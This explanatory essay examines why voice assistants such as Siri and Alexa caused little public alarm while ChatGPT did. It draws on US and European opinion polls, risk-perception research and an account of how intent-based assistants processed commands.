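# Why voice assistants raised little public alarm and chat models did

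## Voice assistants, chat models and how public concern is measured

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken commands. Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant are the best-known examples, and before 2023 they used fixed commands and prepared replies. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chat model is a large language model tuned for conversation and offered through a text window. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

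People can use ordinary language with both voice assistants and chat models, but the public reacted to them very differently. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2017, 46% of US adults said they used voice assistants (Olmstead, *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants, mostly on their smartphones*, 2017). Some people worried about privacy, but few saw the assistants themselves as dangerous. Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) came after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, then a text-only program.

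### From Siri to GPT-4

Apple announced Siri on 4 October 2011 as a feature of the iPhone 4S, which went on sale ten days later. Apple (2011) said Siri could make calls, send messages, schedule meetings and reminders, take notes, search the internet and give directions. It also said Siri understood enough context to give a weather forecast when a user asked about needing an umbrella at the weekend.

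Google followed in 2012 with Google Now, which showed information on cards, often before the user asked for it. It came with Jelly Bean, a version of the Android phone software that Google's *Android @ I/O* (2012) introduced that June. On 2 April 2014, Microsoft presented software developers with its own assistant, Cortana, which Microsoft (2014) said ran on the company's search engine, Bing.

Voice assistants then moved from phones to speakers in the home. Amazon launched the Echo, a voice-operated speaker, on 6 November 2014. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa*, compared it with Siri and noted that owners could leave it on all day. When the Echo went on general sale the following year, Amazon listed its original functions as music, weather, news, timers and alarms, shopping and to-do lists, and information from Wikipedia and the web. The company had since added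 others, such as switching on a lamp.

Google introduced Google Assistant in May 2016. Its *I/O* post described the product as "an ongoing two-way dialogue" between the user and the company. At the launch, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "an order of magnitude ahead" of everyone else in conversational understanding, according to The Register's *Google slaps Siri with Assistant and Amazon with Home device* (2016). The largest technology companies were therefore advertising conversational machines six years before ChatGPT, and this advertising caused little public alarm.

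OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) said the dialogue format let the program answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge incorrect premises, but warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company had built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022, so much of the underlying ability existed months before the public used it in this form.

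Two more releases followed. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of Bing with a chat function (Microsoft, 2023). On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, although OpenAI said the difference between the two models was subtle in casual conversation. All three releases fell within fifteen weeks, so a poll from the spring of 2023 cannot show which of them moved opinion.

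### How many people used voice assistants

Lack of exposure does not explain why the public was calm about voice assistants in the earlier years. In a Monmouth University telephone poll of 1,005 US adults in spring 2015, 61% said they owned a smartphone or other device with voice recognition. The share was 79% among people aged 18 to 34.

The 2017 Pew survey gives a closer measure of how many people used voice assistants than device ownership does. It found that 42% of adults used an assistant on a smartphone, 14% on a computer or tablet, and 8% on a stand-alone device such as the Echo (Olmstead). The typical assistant in 2017 was thus a feature of a phone that people already had. Among users, 55% called hands-free operation a major reason for using an assistant, while 22% said that speaking felt more natural than typing.

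In late January 2023, when Monmouth University polled 805 adults, 46% used voice recognition such as Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant at least once a week, and half of those used it every day. Another 16% used it less than weekly, and 38% never did. Pew also reported 46% in 2017, but it counted anyone who used an assistant, so the Monmouth figure to compare with it is 62%. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 percentage points, which is too wide for fine comparisons but doesn't cast doubt on the main fact that tens of millions of Americans had talked to machines for years before ChatGPT appeared.

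### What counts as public alarm

Public alarm means that concern stated in surveys, news coverage of danger, and government attention rise together. A rise in only one does not count, because each is a poor guide on its own.

Surveys record what people say once a pollster has raised the subject, so a respondent may express a worry they had not thought of before the call and will not think of again. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In both 2015 and 2023, Monmouth asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" computers with AI. That phrasing places AI in the future, so a respondent with Siri on their phone could condemn AI without judging Siri.

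News content shows what journalists and editors thought worth publishing, which readers may ignore. The number of articles also rises with every product launch, so only coverage of danger is relevant to measuring alarm. Government attention (hearings, official statements and new rules) tends to come late, and officials may be responding to experts, companies or rival governments more than to voters.

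In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts judge to be minor often arouse strong public concern and have large social and economic effects. In their framework, psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify or weaken the response to a hazard. This offers a reason to expect news coverage, public worry and official action to differ. A danger can get heavy news coverage while few people worry about it, or it can worry people for years without officials acting.

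The three indicators also influence one another. Pollsters write questions about what is in the news, reporters cover hearings, and legislators read polls. A rise in all three is better evidence of alarm than a rise in one, but much weaker evidence than three independent measures would provide.

Latent concern is worry that people report when a pollster asks but otherwise think little about. It differs from salience, which is how much a matter is on people's minds, whatever they think of it. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44% of respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, although only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in the field. By January 2023, the share who had heard a lot had almost tripled, to 35%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good barely moved, from 42% to 41%, though worry about human survival grew.

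Having heard a lot about a subject is only a rough measure of its salience, since people can hear about something without thinking about it much. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public was content with AI until ChatGPT made people afraid of it. Much of the worry already existed among people who had voice assistants on their phones.

### How people judge hazards

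Whether a worry stays latent or surfaces depends partly on how people perceive risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues developed the standard method for studying risk perception, the psychometric model, which Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987). It aimed to help regulators understand and anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

The founding study dates from 1978. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave respondents a list of 30 activities and technologies and asked them to judge how risky each one was. Respondents also rated every item on nine characteristics, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* lists:

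- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far the people exposed can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how severe the consequences are

The researchers then used factor analysis, which reduces many overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions. The two that matter most here are dread risk, which is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard seems, and unknown risk, which is how new and poorly understood it seems. Later studies repeatedly found a third dimension, the number of people exposed. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed far more familiar and less dreadful. Lay judgements of risk closely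 tracked ratings of dread and of the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Almost forty years later, US residents ranked the hazards in practically the same order, and dread mattered more than before.

The map with two axes is still a simplification. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on the same kind of scales. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the nine ratings, but most of that came from the first, which corresponded to dread and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each item was. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not cleanly match the old unknown dimension, because newness and unfamiliarity went at least as much with the first. Dread is therefore the better established of the two, and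 an argument that rests on novelty alone needs more support.

With that caution, the scales help describe how a voice assistant differs from a chat model. The table is only an illustration, since no respondents supplied these placements and another observer might fill in some cells differently.

| Characteristic | Voice assistant, about 2017 | Chat model, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The owner can switch it off or ignore it | A person can close the window but cannot stop employers, students or publishers from using it |
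| Catastrophic potential | Few people could picture a disaster that started with a timer or a playlist | People could picture mass job losses or machines beyond human control |
| Newness | Familiar from several years of phones | Months old |
| Understanding among users | A short list of functions, which users soon learned | No list; users found out by trying |
| Understanding among experts | Makers had specified the commands and replies | OpenAI asked users for help in finding "novel risks" |

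On this reading, voice assistants are low on both dread and unknown risk, and chat models are higher on both, with the larger gap probably on unknown risk. But dread is itself a reaction, so saying that people feared chat models because the models inspired dread only restates the fear. It doesn't explain which property of the systems, or of the reporting about them, produced it.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applied the psychometric model to AI, describes a pattern across many technologies in which people tend to see the more useful ones as safer. ChatGPT could do far more for its users than Siri could, so if perceived usefulness alone had determined public concern, ChatGPT should have caused less alarm.

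Slovic's other contribution is the idea of an event's signal value, which is how far people take the event as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the harm it did itself. Decision Research, Slovic's institute, links signal value to the perception that a mishap provides new information about the likelihood of similar or more destructive ones. It says signal value determines how serious a mishap seems, how much coverage it gets and its long-run costs to the responsible industry. Its examples of high-signal events are the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger killed seven people and Bhopal killed thousands, so the three events were not alike in death toll.

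The same idea suggests why the frequent failures of voice assistants drew little notice. In the Pew survey, 16% of users said their assistant responded accurately "not very often", and another 42% said it did so only some of the time. A misheard request showed that speech recognition was still poor. It gave users no reason to expect a more powerful failure later, and if anything it made the machine look harmless. A chat model that wrote a competent essay had done no damage either, but a reader could easily take the essay as a sign of what the next version would do.

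### Candidate causes

Many things changed at once between Siri and ChatGPT, so a straight comparison of the two cannot show which change mattered. Cases that had one feature without the others are more informative. The candidate causes are these:

- Years of daily use may have taught people how little voice assistants could do, and so kept any larger fear of them from forming.
- Worry about assistants may have gone to microphones and personal data, leaving little for the technology itself.
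- Chat models had fluency, the ability to produce connected, natural language that fits the conversation, and people may have taken it for intelligence.
- They also had generality, the ability to handle tasks across many subjects that nobody programmed one by one, which brought far more occupations within reach of the machine.
- Some chat models gave agency cues, meaning behaviour that suggests goals, feelings or a will of the system's own.
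- Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT free of charge, so people could form a view of it at first hand.
- News media may have turned a product launch into a story about danger.
- Prominent experts warned of catastrophe in public, and governments responded, which may have told people that the worry was respectable.

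## What surveys recorded before and after ChatGPT

Any explanation of the alarm has to fit its timing. ChatGPT's release alone cannot explain it if opinion turned while people were still talking mainly to Siri and Alexa, or only months after ChatGPT came out. The most useful evidence comes from the few pollsters who asked the public the same question before and after November 2022.

### Monmouth's questions in 2015 and 2023

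In 2015 and again in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Monmouth University polled the public with the same four general questions about the effects of AI.

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Thinking machines would hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% | +2 |
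| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% | +11 |

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone because it includes the sampling errors of both. These errors are independent, so the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Monmouth published margins of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, which gives √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points, for a change between them. Only the rise in worry about human existence exceeds this margin.

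The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because Monmouth adjusted the 2023 margin for sample design but not the 2015 one. If sample design reduced precision equally in both polls, the margin for a change between them would be about 7.7 points, which is still smaller than the 11-point rise.

Monmouth University found that the share who were "very worried" about human existence rose from 16% to 25%, while the share who were "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%. The two middle answers hardly changed. Monmouth also asked about five specific uses of AI in both years, and opinion clearly hardened on one of them, armed drones that choose their own targets. The share who called these a bad idea rose from 54% to 63%. Both fears that grew were about machines killing people. The war in Ukraine, then in its first year, may have influenced the answers about drones.

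News of ChatGPT does not explain the rise in worry about human existence well, although 60% of respondents in January 2023 had heard of products like it. If it had produced the worry, worry should have risen most among the people who had heard most. But people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%, while the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. Among those aged 55 and over, worry rose from 49% to 61%. These age groups are small, with margins of error of ten points or more, so the age pattern is only suggestive.

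Pessimism about AI's overall effect is much older than either poll. Cambridge Reports, a research firm, asked the same harm-or-good question in 1987, when 39% of Americans expected more harm than good. That share barely changed over the next 36 years. Optimism fell, mostly before 2015, and gave way to ambivalence more than to fear. The share who expected more good than harm dropped from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023, while the share who expected equal amounts of each rose from 29% to 43% and then 46%.

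### Worry in the years of the voice assistant

In the autumn of 2017, while voice assistants were spreading, Gallup surveyed 3,297 US adults by mail for *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018), its report with Northeastern University. Of these adults, 47% used an assistant on their phone and 22% used one on a home speaker. When asked about AI's effect on their lives so far, 79% called it very or mostly positive, and 74% expected the same in ten years' time.

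In 2017, 73% of the same respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 23% of those in work worried about losing their own job to new technology. Workers without a four-year degree were more likely to worry (28%) than those with one (15%).

They also did not count serious harm from AI among the main dangers of the coming decade. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Each respondent considered five global risks, drawn at random from a list of 15, and judged how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be. Respondents rated harm from AI, like harm from synthetic biology, among the less likely and less severe risks. The ranking is more informative than the probabilities, which were high for every risk. On average, respondents put the chance that someone would use weapons of mass destruction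 at 49%.

GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests two explanations for this result. Americans may not have seen AI as a major global risk, or they may have expected the danger to arrive after the ten-year period. In support of the second, 12% of respondents said that machines able to outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks would have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. But the median respondent also saw a 54% chance of such machines within ten years, so anyone who held both views must have expected the catastrophe to come some time after the machines.

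In the same survey, 82% agreed that AI and robots require careful management. A year earlier, 88% of people in the European Union had agreed with a nearly identical statement. It is easy to agree with such a statement, whether one is mildly cautious or terrified. Alongside AI's low ranking among global risks, this agreement looks like latent concern. Most people wanted oversight of AI, but few seem to have thought the matter urgent.

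Some surveys before ChatGPT also recorded higher figures for fear of extinction. The best known is *57% See Artificial Intelligence as Threat to Human Race* (2019), a ScottRasmussen.com and HarrisX survey of 1,004 registered voters on 17 and 18 April. In it, 57% called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, slightly higher than the 55% Monmouth recorded in January 2023. 16% called it a very serious threat, and 10% said it was no threat at all. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) includes a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat.

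The polls differ too much to safely conclude that the increase from 44% to 55% had already happened by 2019, although the figures suggest this when put in date order. HarrisX reported every voter as either seeing a threat or not seeing one, and in November 2018 it put the share who saw one at 54%. A Brookings survey that year found that 32% thought AI was a threat to humanity, 24% did not, and 44% did not know or gave no answer. Much of the gap between 32% and 54% probably came from how each pollster treated people who had no opinion.

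The 2019 poll is also weak evidence that fear was rising at the time. Its result differed from the November poll's by three points, and if both samples were about the same size, a difference of up to 4.4 points could be due to chance. KREM, a regional news outlet, nevertheless reported that Americans were "becoming more afraid" of AI.

### When concern rose

Pew Research Center's surveys date the change more closely. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the first week of November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The next survey, of 11,004 people, found 38%. Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) dates it to 12 to 18 December 2022, so interviewing began twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, Pew shortened "artificial intelligence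 computer programs" to "artificial intelligence" in the question, but that change seems too slight to have hidden a large rise in concern.

By the summer of 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited had risen 14 points in about eight months, to 52%. That is far larger than chance would explain in samples of this size. Most of the rise came from people with mixed feelings: the "equally concerned and excited" group fell from 46% to 36%, and the "more excited" group from 15% to 10%.

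Pew's flat result in December 2022 also affects how to interpret Monmouth's 11-point rise in worry about human existence, because Monmouth polled less than six weeks after Pew finished. The whole rise could have happened in those weeks, but some of it more likely built up over the preceding years, as the 2017 and 2019 polls would suggest. However, the two pollsters asked about different things, and fear of extinction may have responded to ChatGPT faster than general concern did.

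Greater awareness of AI does not explain the timing either. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quoted Pew's finding that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points between December 2022 and the summer survey, to 33%. Concern rose by twice as much. In Monmouth's polls, awareness had grown without making people more pessimistic overall. What people heard in 2023, or could now try for themselves, seems to have mattered more than how much they heard.

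Another repeated survey finds a rise in the same period. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 different adults in April and May 2023. Respondents said whether they agreed that robots and AI systems may be harmful to three sets of people:

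| May be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | +8.0 |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | +5.9 |
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | +5.5 |

Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for a change between polls about 4.2 points. All three increases were larger than that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The largest was in the belief that AI may harm the respondent personally. People still saw more danger to future generations than to themselves, but the gap narrowed slightly, from 18.5 points to 16. In 2017 most workers expected AI to eliminate jobs but did not fear for their own, so a growing sense of personal threat would be a real change. The AIMS figures are only weak evidence of such a change, because the item does not specify any kind of harm.

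Other events besides ChatGPT's release fell between the AIMS surveys. In the summer of 2022, for example, a Google engineer publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. But Pew found general concern flat that December, so events before ChatGPT are less likely to have caused most of the rise in the sense of threat. If general concern and the sense of threat moved together, both rose mainly between January and May 2023.

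Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 with one of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups considered seven kinds of decision: detecting fake news, pricing insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a course of treatment and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for an AI system to decide rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

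None of the seven decisions involves a chat model. The researchers told respondents what to count as AI, gave Alexa and Siri as the first example, and asked them to ignore film machines such as HAL 9000. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT. They seem to have applied whatever they learned from the chat model boom to quite different systems, including some that had existed for years. Two surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since other events in those 17 months could have contributed.

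The Swiss change varied by education and gender. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans. An average shift of six or seven points can therefore hide large differences between groups.

Americans' opinion of text generation, the chat models' most visible ability, appears to have improved slightly over the same months. In late January 2023, 13% told YouGov that AI text generation was good for society and 36% that it was bad. By late May, according to AI Impacts, those figures were 19% and 34%. If Pew and the AIMS survey are right, general concern about AI was rising at the same time. Either people worried about something other than the text itself, such as where the technology was heading, or the worry came from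 people who had formed no opinion of the text.

### After 2023

Concern then stopped rising among adults overall. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the full series, including a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
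|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Overall concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even though the systems have become far more capable. Between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. After that, it rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell every year among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%. These opposite movements partly explain why the overall figure has stayed level.

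The question can also miss a change in strength. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened by 2026 would give the same answer both times. Answers to Pew's more specific question about jobs did change. In 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and in 2026, 71% did. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. This suggests that the later rise among young adults has a lot to do with work, whatever caused the jump in 2023. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found more concern than excitement among US adults in March 2026.

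Fear of extinction levelled off sooner. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. The three-point drop is close to what sampling alone could produce, but there is no sign of a further rise. The share who were not very or not at all concerned grew from 40% to 47%. There is no comparable YouGov figure from before ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from these polls how much of the fear was new.

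### A longer series from Europe

The longest run of comparable questions outside the United States comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey in EU member states. It asked about robots in 2012 and 2014, and about robots and AI together in 2017 and 2024. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported the results of the first two surveys. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) gives the results for April and May 2024, based on interviews with 26,415 people, and the changes since March 2017.

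| Percentage who agreed that these technologies | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require careful management | 91 | 89 | 88 | 84 |
| Steal people's jobs | 70 | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| Are a good thing for society because they help people | 76 | 72 | 68 | 63 |

Adding "AI" to the wording probably matters little for the first row. Zhang and Dafoe asked some Americans about robots, some about AI and some about both, and found no real difference in the share who wanted careful management.

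These results show no jump in alarm. Fewer Europeans believed in 2024 than in 2017 that the machines steal jobs, and fewer said that they need careful management. Approval also fell, by five points over those seven years, which include the release of ChatGPT. It had fallen faster, by eight points, in the previous five years, the period of Siri and the first Echo.

Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, examined that earlier cooling using answers from 80,396 people in 27 countries. They combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9, which fell from 6.2 in 2012 to 5.8 in 2017. This drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation is conventionally considered small. Comfort with a robot helper at work fell more, while comfort with robot surgery rose very slightly. To explain the trend, they pointed to a psychological theory that people give more weight to the attractions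 of something new while it is remote, and to its drawbacks as it comes closer. Interviewers had described robots as machines that clean, rescue people or work on a factory floor, so the decline isn't a direct measure of attitudes to voice assistants. It does mean that wariness of automation could grow for years without public alarm.

People in the EU became less positive about digital technology in general, but not about robots and AI at work. In 2024, 62% thought the most recent digital technologies had a positive effect on the economy, down 13 points from 2017, and 56% thought they had a positive effect on society, down 8 points. The definition included smartphones, laptops and video calls as well as AI, so chat models may not have caused the decline. The share with a positive view of robots and AI at work was 62%, up one point.

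A seven-year gap between surveys can hide changes such as a fall in worry before 2022 and a rise after it. A preliminary survey that GovAI published in February 2023 suggests such a rise. In it, 91% of Americans agreed that AI requires careful management, up from 83% in 2018, and GovAI reported a rise in Europe too. AI Impacts cautions that these partial results may not be representative. The Swiss study, which had a much shorter gap, also found a change, but unlike the Eurobarometer it asked about handing decisions over to a machine. There is no clear European counterpart to the American jump of 2023, at least on the general questions that Europeans have answered since 2012.

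### How much the worry occupied people

A rise in stated concern need not mean that people think about AI more often. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came closest to measuring how often they do in a poll of 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023. It asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. Only 8% said "a lot" or "nearly all the time", while 71% said "only a little bit" or "not at all". In a YouGov poll earlier that month, 46% had said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Most people who expressed that concern evidently did not worry about it much in daily life.

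When Rethink Priorities repeated the question in June, the first group was still 8% and the second was 68%, so two more months of intense public discussion had made little difference. AI Impacts lists no daily-worry question from before ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the 8% was already an increase.

Question wording strongly affects how frightened the public appears. Anthis and colleagues report that 47.9% of respondents in the AIMS survey's supplement of May to July 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities instead asked how likely extinction was within a given period, and estimated that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. Some people agree with almost any statement in a poll, and the AIMS item set no date. Open questions avoid both problems. When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2023 for their reaction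 to AI, 16% gave answers like "afraid", "scared" or "dangerous", according to AI Impacts' summary.

Other dangers still worried people more than AI did. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans. In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% saw AI as a risk to humanity, but the Washington Examiner's *Majority sees artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity, new poll shows* noted that AI was not a priority when pollsters asked about political issues. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked about seven dangers over the next 50 years. AI ranked sixth for worry and last for the risk that it could cause a breakdown of civilisation. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had ranked it similarly low in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release.

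## How voice assistants worked and what daily use taught people

People may have stayed calm about voice assistants because years of use showed them how limited the devices were and made the devices too ordinary to think about. To judge this explanation, it helps to know how assistants handled requests and what happened when they failed.

### One command, step by step

Suppose someone says "Hey Siri, set a timer for ten minutes" to an iPhone. "Hey Siri" is the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant. According to Apple's *Hey Siri*, a very small speech recogniser runs all the time and listens only for those two words. It converts the sound at each instant into probabilities for different speech sounds, then combines these over time into a score for how likely it is that the user said the phrase. If the score is high enough, the rest of Siri processes the words that follow. (The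 permanently open microphone also led to worries about eavesdropping.)

Speech recognition turns those words into text, and the assistant then has to identify what the text asks for. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) describes a well-established method for assistants such as Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Cortana. The program first assigns the request to a domain, which is a subject area such as weather or music. It then chooses an intent, which is one of the actions available in that domain, and fills the slots, which are the details the action needs. For the timer, the result might look like this:

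⟨domain, intent, slots⟩ = ⟨alarms and timers, set timer, duration = 10 minutes⟩

*An Overview of End-to-End Language Understanding and Dialog Management* (Sarikaya, Crook and colleagues, 2016) explains how Microsoft's Cortana produced such a result. Each domain had a classifier that scored how well the request fitted that domain, a model that chose the intent, and another that labelled the words that belonged in slots. Cortana could then convert values such as times and dates into a standard form.

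*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues at Amazon, 2017) compares an intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's parameters. In those terms, the spoken command becomes set_timer(duration = 10 minutes). Ordinary software starts the countdown and returns a reply, typically a prepared sentence with a gap for the number, such as "Ten minutes, starting now". A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

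Voice assistants used machine learning, which let people phrase a request in many ways. "Start a ten-minute timer" could lead to the same intent as a differently worded command. But the models could only match a request to intents that developers had defined.

### Requests outside the list

If the same person asks for a wedding toast, there is no suitable intent. Cortana's designers added a web domain for such requests, which Sarikaya and colleagues describe as standing for "everything else in the world" that the assistant had no explicit response for. A request that fitted nothing more specific went to a search engine, and in other cases the assistant apologised. Firstpost's *AI Race* (2023), a syndicated New York Times article, calls Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and-control systems" that recognise a finite list of requests and reply that they can't help with the rest.

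The table shows how three requests might go. The labels are illustrative, since each company used its own.

| Request | Domain | Intent | Slots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Set a timer for ten minutes" | Alarms and timers | Set timer | Duration = 10 minutes | A countdown and a short confirmation |
| "How is the weather in New York?" | Weather | Get forecast | Place = New York | A forecast |
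| "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" | Web, or none | None | None | Search results or an apology |

Someone who asked a voice assistant to write a toast and got a page of search results had reason to think it could not write at all. Even a clumsy toast would have shown them that it could write and might improve.

### Why each new ability needed engineers

Goyal, Metallinou and Matsoukas (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Expansion of Natural Language Understanding Functionality for Intelligent Agents*, describe how developers added abilities to Alexa. To let people ask for recipes, developers first defined an intent, such as FindRecipeIntent, and a slot, such as FoodItem. They wrote common phrases like "find a recipe for chicken" and compiled a list of foods. Software could then replace "chicken" with other foods on the list to make artificial training sentences. Developers also collected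 more phrases, wrote variations by hand and extended the list. The paper calls this process "time and data intensive".

Outside developers usually supplied much less. Across about 200 abilities they had built for Alexa, the median had three intents, one slot and 42 example phrases. Goyal and colleagues improved these abilities by first training a model on 4 million requests from Alexa's established domains. The median share of requests with at least one error fell from 9.2% to 7.9%, but someone still had to define each new ability.

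Amazon's software teams wanted voice features much faster than its language experts could add them, according to Kumar and colleagues. So the company built tools that let other programmers define abilities, called skills, and by November 2017 there were more than 25,000. Amazon kept skills separate and required customers to enable them, so that a bad skill wouldn't spoil the main product. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this made skills harder to reach and the interaction less natural. A simple question such as "How can I bake an apple pie?" was also hard to handle, because several recipe skills might be able to answer it.

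Siri was slow to change too. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer who began working on improving it in 2014, told the New York Times that adding a few phrases could mean rebuilding the whole database, which took up to six weeks. More complex features, such as new search tools, could take nearly a year, he said. Apple declined to comment on his account.

Users therefore saw assistants improve one function at a time. An owner might learn that Alexa could now order a pizza or dim a lamp, but could infer little from that about what else it might soon do. This design made it almost impossible for an assistant to surprise people with an ability nobody had programmed.

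### What people asked assistants to do

The most detailed evidence of what people did with assistants comes from the devices' own logs. In *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues analysed 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users and 65,499 from 88 Google Home users, and interviewed 19 people. The logs ran from May 2015 to August 2017. The most common commands on both devices were for playing music, searching for information and controlling household equipment such as lights.

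Mozilla reports that in a study its researchers took part in, household equipment accounted for about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands. People also asked for jokes, weather reports and timers.

On days when they used the device, Alexa users gave an average of 18.2 commands and Google Home users gave 23.2. In the logs, 11% of Alexa entries and 17% of Google Home entries were either commands the device hadn't understood or conversation it had mistaken for a command. At average use, that is about two failures a day with Alexa and four with Google Home. The companies log errors differently, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the two products.

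Some failures showed how the assistants worked. One man complained that the speaker in his kitchen did not respond properly to "turn the light off", though anyone in the room would have known which light he meant. He had to say "turn the kitchen light off".

Other studies suggest that people rarely went beyond short commands. Purao and Meng studied eight elderly people who had an Echo at home and found that they kept to single commands. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) similarly describes speech with such systems as constrained and task-oriented. Amazon had expected the Echo to increase shopping, but a former leader there told the New York Times that few customers used it to order anything. A former Google manager said the company gradually realised that most people used its assistant only for a few simple tasks, such as starting timers and playing music.

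### How failure lowered expectations

Luger and Sellen's *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016) gives the best account of what users concluded when assistants failed. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they interviewed 14 people who considered themselves regular users of an assistant. Most were British, and ten used Siri.

All but one of the users had begun by playing with the assistant, for example by looking for humorous replies its makers had hidden. These replies worked well because someone had written them in advance. Practical requests were less reliable, and most users had made up their minds about an assistant after it failed at an important task two to six times. "I gave it the benefit of the doubt," one woman said, before deciding "you're always going to be rubbish". After failures at harder tasks, people often used the assistant only for very basic ones, such as setting reminders.

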